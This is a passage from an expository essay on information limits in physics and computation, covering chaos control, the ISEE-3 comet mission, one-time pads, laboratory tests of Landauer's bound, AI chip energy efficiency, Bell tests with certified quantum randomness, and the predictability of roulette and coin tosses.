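The simple formula assumes an error-free link between the sensor and the controller. For a noisy link, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that a capacity of log₂ g is still necessary but may not be enough. If the link can never carry a message with complete certainty, occasional large errors remain possible, and their probability falls only slowly with their size. For a nonlinear system, the simple formula applies to the problem of keeping the system near one point. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasizes that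 this is a fundamentally different problem from bringing the system under control from any starting state.

### Controlling chaos with small pushes

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information that a controller needs but doesn't specify how to use it. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) gave a practical method for controlling chaotic systems. A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many repeating patterns, or unstable periodic orbits, without settling into any of them. The experimenter picks a useful pattern, waits until the system comes near it, and then slightly adjusts a setting to move the system towards the pattern. Repeating the adjustment at each step keeps the system there. The experimenter doesn't need the system's equations, because a record of one measured quantity is enough to find the patterns and work out the adjustments.

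A simple equation shows how small the adjustments can be. Let each value of x determine the next by the rule

x → rx(1 − x), with r = 3.9.

The values jump about chaotically, but if x is exactly 0.7436, it stays there. If x is 0.01 too high, the next value will be 0.019 too low, and the error will keep growing. Raising r to 4 for one step reduces that next error from 0.019 to 0.0008, so the following adjustment can be less than a tenth as large. In practice, the adjustments never quite stop because of noise and imprecise measurement.

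The method works only once the system has come close to the chosen pattern on its own, which takes longer when the allowed pushes are smaller. For the two-variable system that Ott and colleagues tested on a computer, their formula implies that halving the largest allowed push makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long. A burst of noise can also knock the system away from the pattern, and the controller then has to wait again. If this happens often, the method fails.

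Chaos can even be an advantage. Ott (2006), in a later article also titled *Controlling Chaos*, considers a chemical reactor whose output varies chaotically. Under suitable conditions, its average output is a weighted average of what it would produce in each repeating pattern, so unless all the patterns are equally productive, some must produce more than the uncontrolled reactor. An operator can switch to one of them by slightly adjusting a valve. A reactor that ran steadily would need a larger change to offer the same choice.

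Ott reports that experimenters have used the method on mechanical systems, lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions. A variant held a chaotic electronic circuit in repeating patterns up to 23 cycles long. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reports the first experiment that used this sensitivity to move a chaotic system quickly from any starting state to any chosen state it could reach. These results show that small pushes work on real, noisy equipment, but the same method may not work on the weather, which has far more unstable directions to measure and push.

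### A spacecraft on a sensitive path

NASA steered a spacecraft along a chaotic path several years before the 1990 paper. It launched ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind from a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, towards the Sun. Orbits around this point are unstable, like the broom on a palm. According to eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE (International Cometary Explorer) mission*, controllers kept the spacecraft in place for almost four years with 15 small corrections, about 82 days apart, which changed its speed by an average of 2 metres per second. An error in this kind of orbit grows roughly thirtyfold in 82 days, so the data-rate theorem requires only about five new bits of information per correction.

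In June 1982 the controllers began moving the spacecraft away, and later aimed it at the comet Giacobini-Zinner. It swung past the Moon five times, the last time at a height of about 120 kilometres. A slight change of course before such a pass becomes a large one afterwards, so the Moon's gravity did much of the redirecting. eoPortal lists 15 burns on this part of the journey, while Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015) gives 37.

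Shortly before the encounter, increased activity on the comet altered its orbit. The controllers delayed their final correction by a few days to measure the new orbit better, then changed the spacecraft's speed by only 2.3 metres per second. Drew Ex Machina reports that they aimed to pass 7,800 kilometres from the comet's nucleus, with an estimated error of 600 kilometres. On 11 September 1985 the spacecraft passed at 7,862 kilometres, according to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE*, and became the first to fly past a comet. Ott argues that the mission's success depended on the chaotic motion of a spacecraft under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon. In a less sensitive system, the remaining fuel might not have been enough.

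The spacecraft passed near the Earth again in 2014, and a private group tried to steer it into a new orbit. The thrusters failed because the gas that forced fuel into them had run out. The spacecraft flew past the Moon and went back to orbiting the Sun. Drew Ex Machina reports that its new orbit isn't known well enough to predict exactly where it will be when it next approaches the Earth, around 2030. The sensitivity that helps people steer a system they can measure and push is a disadvantage when they can only watch it.

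### Opponents who choose at random

A ball or a spacecraft doesn't try to be unpredictable, but an opponent may. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins a penny if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. A player who decides by tossing a fair coin will break even on average against any opponent. If the opponent chooses heads with probability h, the chance of a match is

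½h + ½(1 − h) = ½,

whatever h is. Even an ideal reasoner with a perfect copy of the player's brain could do no better than break even, as long as it could not predict the coin.

Random choice is useful here only because the opponent is trying to predict the player. Touchette and Lloyd prove that when a controller acts on a physical system without observing it, choosing at random never lowers entropy more than the best single action does. Randomising also has a drawback, since a player who decides by tossing a coin cannot take advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

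People are poor at choosing randomly without a coin. In the early 1950s Shannon and his colleague David Hagelbarger built simple machines at Bell Labs that beat people at this game by detecting patterns in their choices. A machine that guessed a player's choices correctly 60 percent of the time would have the same edge as Kelly's gambler with the 60 percent coin, and could double its money about every 34 rounds.

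More complicated games offer weaker players less protection. A poker player, for example, has to bluff with the right probability in each situation, and finding those probabilities takes a huge amount of calculation. An AI program beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, partly because it was better at choosing when to be unpredictable.

### A code that no computer can break

Randomness can also keep a message secret from an ideal reasoner. To use a one-time pad, the sender writes the message as 0s and 1s and takes a random key of the same length. Wherever the key has a 1, the sender flips the corresponding digit of the message. The receiver uses a copy of the key to flip the same digits back.

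In 1949 Shannon published a proof that a message coded with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, reveals nothing about the original except its length. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the coded message 0110. Trying all 16 possible keys, which are equally likely, would produce all 16 four-digit binary messages, with no sign of which one the sender wrote. The mutual information between the coded message and the original is zero, so no computer, however powerful, could work out the original from the coded message alone.

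Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much entropy as the message. A thousand-page document needs a secret key of about a thousand pages, which the sender must deliver safely to the receiver in advance. Most encryption therefore uses short keys, and its security depends on the unproved assumption that nobody can find a fast way to break it.

Users of one-time pads have made mistakes that the proof doesn't cover. If a sender uses a key twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two coded messages so that the key cancels out. The result reveals where the originals differ, and the eavesdropper can then work out both by guessing likely words. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued duplicate pages of some of its pads, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

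Poor randomness is another weakness. If a program generates a long pad from a 256-bit starting number, there are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible pads, so secrecy once again depends on the eavesdropper's computing power. Some real generators have been much weaker. From 2006 to 2008, a programming mistake in the Debian operating system limited its encryption software to about 32,000 keys of each type, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

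An intruder can also steal the key. Shannon's proof covers a message only while it is in transit, so a spy who can read it on the sender's screen does not need to break the code.

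## Laboratory and hardware measurements of the energy cost of computing

Nobody tested the Landauer bound directly until about fifty years after Landauer proposed it. At room temperature the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, far too little heat for an ordinary thermometer to detect. In 1997 the physicist Ken Sekimoto showed how to calculate the work done on a particle and the heat it gives to its surroundings from the known forces on it and a record of its path. The first tests used this method, so they depend on the standard theory of how small particles move in a fluid.

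### A bead in a laser trap

A group in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The memory was a silica bead two micrometres wide, in water. A laser beam jumped between two points 10,000 times a second and held the bead at one or the other, with an energy barrier in between. The left position stood for 0 and the right for 1.

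At full laser power, random collisions with water molecules would carry the bead across the barrier only about once every 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier until the bead would cross about once every ten seconds, and moved the water cell so that the flow pushed the bead to the left. They then stopped the flow and raised the barrier again. They followed the same steps whichever side the bead started on.

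The slower the erasure, the less heat it released. When the push lasted τ seconds, the average heat was close to

Q = kT (0.69 + 8.15/τ),

where 0.69 is ln 2, the value that Landauer predicted for infinitely slow erasure. When Bérut and colleagues let the data determine that value instead, they got 0.72, with an uncertainty of 0.15 on each measurement. Some individual runs released less heat than the bound because the molecules happened to knock the bead the right way. The bound applies only to the average.

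The bead ended up on the wrong side in at least one run in twenty, and imperfect erasure has a lower minimum. If erasure succeeds with probability p, the bound becomes

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

which is 0.49 kT at 95 percent success and only 0.19 kT at 80 percent. Bérut and colleagues therefore averaged only the runs in which the bead finished on the left, which approximates perfect erasure. They also measured only the heat from the push. They relied on simulations for the rest, which came to about a tenth of the bound.

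### The same steps without erasure

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, solved the problem of imperfect erasure with a trap whose wells were defined in software. A camera photographed a particle 200 nanometres wide every 10 milliseconds. A computer calculated the force that two wells of a chosen shape would exert at the particle's position, and electrodes applied that force. The barrier between the wells could then be high enough to make accidental crossings very rare.

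The work extrapolated to 0.71 kT for infinitely slow erasure, with an uncertainty of 0.03 kT. Jun and colleagues also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells to one side. The particle ended up in either well at random, so they erased nothing, and the work came to 0.05 kT. This rules out the possibility that moving the barrier alone required kT ln 2 of work. Both figures leave out the energy used by the camera and computer, which was vastly greater.

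The same laboratory later used two unequal wells, and the average work could then be less than kT ln 2. This doesn't break the bound, because its usual form assumes that the two states are equivalent. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of experiments on several kinds of equipment, covers the case of unequal wells.

Other experimenters have done the reverse, using information to obtain work. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes a device made of two tiny metal islands, with single electrons tunnelling between them at about 0.1 kelvin. The device delivered nearly kT ln 2 of work for each bit of information about the electron.

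### Magnets and cold atoms

In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014) used nickel-iron magnets less than 100 nanometres across, which are closer to the magnetic bits on a hard disk than a bead in water is. Each magnet tends to point one way or the other along its longer axis. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second pushed every magnet into the same direction. The experimenters reflected a laser off about 10,000 magnets to measure how their magnetization followed the fields, and used this to calculate the energy each magnet absorbed.

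The average over five trials was 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, with an uncertainty of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹. That is about twice the bound, as IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing* reports. A separate set of runs gave 4.2 × 10⁻²¹. Hong and colleagues attribute most of the excess to magnets slightly out of line with the fields. The published version, *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016), reports that the result is consistent with the bound, but the measurement is much less precise than the one from the feedback trap. Warming the magnets from 300 to 400 kelvin should have raised the heat by a third, but variation between runs hid any such change. The fields took 20 minutes to complete a cycle, and the measured energy excludes the energy needed to generate them.

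Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) used ultracold atoms to test a more general form of Landauer's principle in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, a preprint of work published in 2025. They held two clouds of rubidium atoms side by side at 49 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, quickly raised a barrier between them, and tracked them for up to 65 milliseconds. They then treated one stretch of the paired clouds as the memory and the rest as its surroundings.

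In a generalized form of Landauer's principle, the memory's change in entropy and the energy passed to the surroundings together equal the change in mutual information between the memory and the surroundings plus the change in how far the surroundings are from thermal equilibrium. Aimet and colleagues' measurements agreed with the theory. But the equation follows mathematically if the atoms are isolated from everything else, so the agreement is mainly evidence that they were isolated. The experiment did not erase a bit and gives no figure for heat per bit.

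### Speed, errors and heat

Friction makes the bead release extra heat when it moves quickly. The drag on it is proportional to its speed, so covering the same distance in half the time takes twice the work against drag. The formula from Lyon gives about 2.3 kT of heat for a five-second push, and about two minutes to get within 10 percent of the bound. Karel Proesmans and colleagues showed in 2020 that the extra work of erasing a bit in a limited time is generally inversely proportional to that time.

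How slowly a bit must be erased to approach the Landauer bound depends on the device. Small, light memories settle faster than a bead in water, and in 2018 experimenters quickly erased bits in molecular magnets at 1 kelvin with energy use close to the bound. A machine can also save energy by tolerating errors. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, measured this trade-off in a micro-mechanical device and got close to the expected minimum.

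Electronic circuits have the same trade-off between speed and heat. To change a bit, a chip charges or discharges a wire. Charging a wire of capacitance C from a supply at a fixed voltage V wastes ½CV², whatever the wire's resistance R. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t much longer than RC, the waste falls to about (RC/t)CV². For example, a rise time of 20RC cuts the waste to a tenth. Ordinary chips use a fixed voltage because it is simple and fast.

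### The energy of one operation on an AI chip

Microsoft rates its Maia 200, an AI chip announced in January 2026, at just over 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second within a power limit of 750 watts. That is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 26 million times the Landauer bound for one bit. Eight-bit operations take twice as much energy. These are peak ratings, and a chip that spends part of its time waiting for data uses more energy for each useful operation.

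The number of bits an arithmetic operation erases depends on the circuit. Multiplying two four-bit numbers need not erase more than 8 bits, because the inputs contain at most 8 bits. A conventional multiplier circuit, however, has dozens of logic gates, and each gate overwrites its previous output. If an operation erases 100 bits in this way, the chip uses about 260,000 times the minimum energy for its own design. A reversible circuit would erase nothing, so the Landauer bound sets no fixed minimum energy for an arithmetic operation.

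Most of the gap comes from the way chips represent and move bits. A millimetre of ordinary chip wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 trillionths of a farad. Charging it to 0.7 volts wastes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, two-thirds of the energy of a four-bit operation on the Maia 200. Lowering the voltage would reduce this loss, but at room temperature the current through a conventional transistor falls at most tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage. Transistors that run on a very low voltage therefore either switch slowly or leak current when they should be off.

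In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient conventional chips could become by adding up the energy needed for switching, wiring and leakage. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. That limit is about 350 times the Maia 200's rating. The two ratios may count operations differently, so they don't show that the gap has grown, but conventional designs still had a lot of room to improve in 2026. A chip at the estimated limit would still use about 74,000 times the Landauer bound for each operation.

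### The brain

Nobody knows how many operations the human brain performs on its 20 watts. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain's abilities would take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Dividing 20 watts by these figures gives between 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. The Maia 200's energy per operation falls inside that range, so it is unclear whether the brain still uses less energy per operation than the best chips. The comparison is also loose because a signal passing between two neurons is not equivalent to a four-bit multiplication.

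Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) estimate in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that training a small language model with a billion parameters took 7.3 billion joules, or about 2 megawatt-hours. A brain running at 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. They call the brain orders of magnitude more efficient than AI, but they compare its power, 20 watts, with the total energy used to train large models, which they give in megawatt-hours. The largest models take far more energy to train than the small one, but many users then share each trained model, whereas each person has to learn from scratch.

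### Reversible chips

Laboratory measurements support Bennett's claim that a computer can avoid the heat of erasure. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes a logically reversible operation on a bit that stored 30 kT of energy. The operation released only 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of the Landauer bound. Operations that destroyed information released much more than the bound.

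Building a processor this way is harder. The power supply has to raise and lower its voltage gradually and take back the energy stored in the wires, and any loss in the supply reduces the benefit. Vaire Computing, a start-up, made a test chip in 2025 that recovered part of its switching energy. The company's own targets are an AI processor in 2027 and, in the longer run, a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency.

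### Learning and control per joule

Energy per operation doesn't measure how much a machine learns or achieves, but Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures that come closer. The first, "epiplexity per joule", is the number of new bits about the structure of its environment that a machine stores for each joule it uses. The second, "empowerment per joule", is the machine's control over outcomes, measured in bits, divided by the energy needed. A robot that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment.

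For a machine that keeps reusing the same memory, the Landauer bound caps the first measure at 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 kelvin. The cap holds only if all the energy is counted, including the energy used to prepare blank memory. A machine supplied with blank memory can copy data into it reversibly with almost no heat, so if the preparation energy is left out, the number of bits per joule has no upper limit. Takahashi and Hayashi treat the cap as a reference point for this reason, and because real hardware is so far below it. They consider the measures more useful for comparing machines tested under identical rules.

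Their worked example compares two language models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. The larger model compresses a test text of a billion words and word fragments by an extra 450 million bits, and training it took an extra 4.4 billion joules. This gives about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the cap. The size of this gap means little, because a test text a thousand times longer would give a result a thousand times higher for the same two models.

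### How far hardware is from the bound

The table compares the energy figures at 300 kelvin. The transistor figure is from Jun and colleagues, who gave about 1,000 kT as the lowest switching energy in 2014. Takahashi and Hayashi assumed the training figure for their worked example rather than measuring it on a chip.

| Process | Joules | Multiple of the bound for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a nanomagnet, very slowly | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 |
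| Switching a transistor, 2014 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1,400 |
| Four-bit operation at the estimated limit of conventional chips | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74,000 |
| One brain operation, if there are 10¹⁵ a second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
| Four-bit operation on the Maia 200, at peak rating | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26 million |
| One operation in training a language model | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4 billion |

AI hardware therefore uses seven to nine orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the Landauer bound for one bit, or about five to seven if each operation erases 100 bits. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the losses in training to idle hardware, moving data to and from memory, cooling, and the learning algorithms. Wires and leaking transistors would keep conventional chips at least tens of thousands of times above the bound, so for now the energy machine intelligence uses depends far more on engineering than on the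 physics of erasure.

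## Experiments on chance: quantum measurements, coins and roulette

Many events that people attribute to chance are at least partly predictable. A roulette ball moves according to ordinary mechanics, and gamblers have used hidden computers to predict where it will land. The best candidates for irreducible chance are the outcomes of measurements on single particles, which physicists have been testing since the 1970s.

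### The CHSH game

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. Albert Einstein suspected that the theory was incomplete and that unknown facts, now called hidden variables, fix each result in advance. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that if nothing travels faster than light, such facts would limit how strongly the results of distant measurements can be correlated.

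John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt (CHSH) published a simpler version in 1969 that can be played as a game. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. In each round, each receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and answers +1 or −1. They win if their answers match, unless both bits are 1, when they win if their answers differ.

Suppose they fix their answers in advance. Alice will answer A₀ if her bit is 0 and A₁ if it is 1, and Bob will answer B₀ or B₁. The score of their plan is

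S = A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

Bob's two answers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0, the other is 2 or −2, and S is at most 2. Switching between plans averages their scores, so the long-run average can't exceed 2 either. The share of rounds won is ½ + S/8, which is at most 75 percent.

Alice and Bob can do better with entangled particles, which share a single quantum state. Each uses the random bit to choose the direction in which to measure one particle of a pair, then gives the result as the answer. With the right directions, each of the four terms contributes 0.71 to the score. S is then 2√2, or about 2.83, and they win 85 percent of rounds. Quantum theory allows no higher score. If experiments with real particles reliably give S above 2, the particles cannot all be carrying preset answers.

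### The experiments of 2015

Early experiments scored above 2 but had loopholes that could have let preset answers produce the same data. If the two measuring stations are close together, a signal could carry Alice's choice of direction to Bob in time to affect his result. If the detectors miss many particles, the ones they catch may be unrepresentative. And if the device that picks the directions is linked to the particles, the particles could carry preset answers that suit the directions picked.

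*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports the first experiment to close both the signalling and detection loopholes. It used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart in Delft. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance, and both stations chose a direction and finished measuring within that time. Each electron also emitted a photon towards a third station between them, and a round counted only if the two photons arrived there in a pattern showing that the electrons were entangled. Every round that counted gave a result, so missed particles could not bias the sample. Over 220 hours, 245 rounds counted, giving S = 2.42 ± 0.20. If the answers were preset, the chance of a result at least this strong would be at most 3.9 percent, so this experiment alone was not conclusive.

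Two experiments with photons gave much stronger evidence the same year. Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues (2015), in *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, sent photons to stations 58 metres apart beneath the Hofburg palace in Vienna. They detected more than 76 percent of the photons on each side, above the two-thirds that the test requires. In their version of the test, preset answers would give a value of at most 0 on average, and they measured 7.27 × 10⁻⁶. The excess is tiny because most rounds contained no photons, but the probability that preset answers would produce one this large is at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹. In Boulder, Colorado, Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues (2015), in *A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, found a corresponding probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷.

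Giustina and colleagues point out that with such strong statistics, the main remaining doubt is whether the experiment contains an ordinary mistake. That is less likely now that several laboratories have got the same result with different equipment. *Event-Ready Bell Test Using Entangled Atoms Simultaneously Closing Detection and Locality Loopholes* (2016) reports another test, on atoms 398 metres apart.

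No experiment can prove that the choice of directions is independent of the particles, because everything in a laboratory shares a common past. Experimenters have made a link less plausible by drawing their choices from unusual sources. *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026) describes a test that used light emitted more than 7 billion years ago by quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. The test scored 2.65, with an uncertainty of 0.02. In the Big Bell Test, more than 100,000 people supplied random bits to 12 laboratories.

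### From a score to a limit on prediction

A score above 2 rules out preset answers in every round, but a predictor might still know most of the results. Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009), in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, calculated the best that any predictor could do. If a pair of devices scores S, the chance of correctly guessing one device's result is at most

P = ½ + ½ √(2 − S²/4).

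The formula comes from a trade-off between a high score and a predictable result. The derivation needs to consider only pairs of particles in the state cos θ |00⟩ + sin θ |11⟩, with θ between 0 and 45 degrees. At 0 degrees the particles are not entangled, and measuring either one in the right direction always gives 0. At 45 degrees they are fully entangled, and each particle's result is like a fair coin toss. In between, the most predictable result has probability cos² θ, or ½(1 + cos 2θ), and the highest possible score is 2√(1 + sin² 2θ). Eliminating θ gives the formula. Mixing different states does not help the predictor.

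Pironio and colleagues also derived a weaker limit, 3/2 − S/4, which assumes only that the devices cannot signal to each other, not the rest of quantum theory.

| Score S | Best chance of a correct guess under quantum theory | Best chance if devices merely cannot signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.4 | 87% | 90% |
| 2.83 | 50% | 79% |

The limits apply even to a predictor that built the devices and sees which directions the experimenters choose. But this assumes that the devices do not communicate during a measurement and that the choices are independent of the particles. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) notes that experimenters must also trust the clocks and rulers they use to rule out signals. *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) calls the results a form of "true" randomness with no deterministic classical counterpart, but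 that description is correct only if these assumptions hold.

An experiment can give strong evidence that some randomness exists without showing that there is a lot of it. The Vienna result corresponds to a CHSH score of only about 2.00003, so under the formula a predictor could be wrong as rarely as once in 140,000 rounds, mostly by guessing that a detector will register nothing. At the quasar test's score of 2.65, a predictor could guess correctly at most about 75 percent of the time.

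### Certified random numbers

Passing statistical tests cannot show that numbers are unpredictable, since a program that follows a fixed rule can pass them. Pironio and colleagues used a Bell test instead. They measured two ytterbium atoms a metre apart 3,016 times over about a month and got a score of 2.414. If they had known this was the devices' exact long-run score, the formula would have guaranteed more than 600 random bits. Because the score could have been partly luck, they could certify only 42 bits, with 99 percent confidence.

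Later experiments have produced more random bits. *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reports 1,024 bits that are unpredictable under any theory that forbids faster-than-light signals and allows free choice of measurements. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a public service that releases 512 bits at a time, along with records that let anyone check the processing for tampering. In its first 40 days, the service succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

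*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) offers a different guarantee, based on how hard a calculation is. A customer sent randomly chosen quantum programs over the internet to a computer with 56 quantum bits, which had to return samples of their output quickly. Supercomputers then checked that the samples fitted the programs. The experimenters certified 71,313 bits on the assumption that an ordinary computer could not have faked the samples in time. That assumption would not hold for an ideal reasoner. The state of 56 quantum bits takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ numbers to describe, few enough for Lloyd's ultimate laptop to simulate the programs and return samples computed by a fixed rule. The guarantee from a Bell test does not depend on the predictor's computing power.

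### Could a machine find the hidden variables?

An article in The Conversation suggests that a super-advanced intelligence might discover hidden variables and use them to predict events that look random to people. The Bell experiments make this unlikely. Suppose a machine beside Alice knew all the hidden variables that determine the results. Because the score is above 2, in some rounds one player's result must depend on the direction the other chose. If Alice's result depended on Bob's choice, the machine could work out from her result what Bob had just chosen, however far away he was, and would so have received a message faster than light.

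A machine that guessed more than 79 percent of results correctly at the maximum score would make such messages possible. Guessing between 50 and 79 percent correctly would show that quantum theory gives the wrong statistics. In 2011 Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner used a test with many more directions to argue that no extension of quantum theory could improve its predictions at all. Critics reply that Colbeck and Renner's definition of free choice already excludes hidden faster-than-light influences.

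The pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie began in 1927 and David Bohm completed in 1952, accepts such influences. Every particle has an exact position, and a wave guides its motion, so the starting positions and the wave determine every result. As Shalm and colleagues explain, a distant event can instantly change the hidden variables. But the theory matches experiments only if the positions are distributed according to quantum probabilities, and in that case nobody can learn them precisely enough to predict more than ordinary quantum theory does. Antony Valentini has proposed that some particles from the early universe might be distributed differently. A machine that found them could make better predictions and send signals faster than light, but there is no evidence that they exist.

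In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the world. The branches together evolve by a fixed rule, so an ideal reasoner could in principle calculate all of them. It still could not tell an experimenter which result to expect, because different future versions of the experimenter will see different results. The best rate of correct predictions in a typical branch is the same as before.

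According to superdeterminism, a cause in the distant past fixed both the measurement results and the experimenters' choices. *Certifying closed labs* concedes that no experiment can rule this out. Physicists usually reject it because it would undermine all scientific inference. A drug trial, for example, would prove nothing if a hidden cause linked the coin tosses that assigned the treatment to which patients would recover anyway. Superdeterminism could allow better predictions if the common cause left traces that a machine could read, but nobody has found any. In the quasar test, the cause would have to date from before the light left the quasars.

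### Timing a roulette ball

Casinos traditionally let roulette players bet while the ball is already moving. A European wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so random bets lose 2.7 percent on average. The ball circles a sloping track, and its speed holds it against the outer rim. Friction slows it until its angular speed ω satisfies

ω² = (g/r) tan α,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the radius of the ball's path and α is the slope of the track. The ball then leaves the rim. If it started at ω₀ and slowed at a steady rate b, this happens after (ω₀ − ω)/b seconds. A player who times a few laps can therefore estimate when and where the ball will come down, and which part of the wheel will be below it.

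*Predicting the outcome of roulette* (Small and Tse, 2012) reviews attempts to predict where the ball will land. The mathematician Edward Thorp, who worked with Shannon, found that about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied were tilted enough to make the ball favour one side. He claimed an average profit of 15 percent on such wheels, or 44 percent with a pocket-sized computer. In the late 1970s Doyne Farmer, Norman Packard and colleagues took a computer hidden in a shoe into casinos. In 2004 three gamblers won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, reportedly with a laser scanner and mobile phones. The police arrested them, but they had broken no law and kept the money. We can't tell from these accounts how much of these people's success was luck.

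Small and Tse tested the method on a level wheel of casino quality. They timed the ball and wheel by hand and predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, which would earn a profit of 18 percent. The sample is far too small to support their claim of an expected return of "at least 18%". The sampling error on the return is about 21 percentage points, and random bets on 18 of the 37 pockets would win at least 13 times in 22 spins about 22 percent of the time.

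They then filmed 700 spins from above. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would explain, but it landed in most other pockets about as often as expected by chance. Their model treats the ball's path as random once the ball hits the metal deflectors and bounces. With more detailed models and faster cameras, some of that scatter might be predictable too, so these results do not establish a limit on how well roulette can be predicted.

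### Machines and people tossing coins

In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery described a machine that launched a coin from a spring so consistently that it always landed heads up if it started heads up. The unpredictability of an ordinary toss must therefore come mostly from variation in how people toss the coin. They also predicted that coins tossed by people land with the same side up as they started about 51 percent of the time, because a wobbling coin spends slightly more time with that side facing up.

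Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this prediction with 48 people and 350,757 tosses. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 50.6 to 50.9. It landed heads 50.0 percent of the time. Each person's same-side rate fell between 48.7 and 60.1 percent, and leaving out the four highest reduced the average only to 50.6. The bias shrank with practice, perhaps because people learned to toss with less wobble, and might almost disappear after about 10,000 tosses.

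The tossers knew the hypothesis, so some might have influenced their results, though Bartoš and colleagues checked video recordings and consider this unlikely. They estimate that someone who saw the starting side could make about $19 from 1,000 one-dollar bets at even odds. The starting side gives only about 0.0002 bits of information about the result.

Outcomes can have equal odds without irreducible randomness. Henri Poincaré explained this with a wheel divided into many narrow red and black sections. A slightly harder push can change the result from red to black, so almost any smooth spread of pushes gives the two colours nearly equal chances. This holds whether the pushes vary because of quantum effects or an ordinary cause such as a tired arm.

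### Does quantum noise decide a coin toss?

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that quantum randomness lies behind every successful everyday use of probability. They start with a calculation much like the pinball one, working out how many collisions it takes to amplify the quantum blur in a ball's path until it is as wide as the ball's radius. For billiard balls that travel a metre between collisions, the blur starts at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres and reaches that width after 8 collisions. Bumper cars take 25 collisions, and molecules in air or water take less than one, so Albrecht and Phillips conclude that the random motion of fluids is entirely quantum.

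They then follow this randomness through to a coin toss. Molecular motion opens and closes channels in nerve cells, which makes the timing of nerve signals vary by about a millisecond. If the hand moves upwards at 5 metres a second and the flip adds another 5, the coin's time in the air varies by about 0.7 milliseconds. They calculate that this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to make the result completely unpredictable.

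Albrecht and Phillips offer this only as a plausibility argument, and their toss is very unusual. Their coin is a centimetre across, rises five metres and spins about 640 times a second. In an ordinary toss, the coin is in the air for about half a second and spins around 40 times a second. The same variation in timing would change the coin's rotation by only 0.03 turns, or about 10 degrees. If nothing else varied, a predictor could call about 95 percent of tosses correctly before they began.

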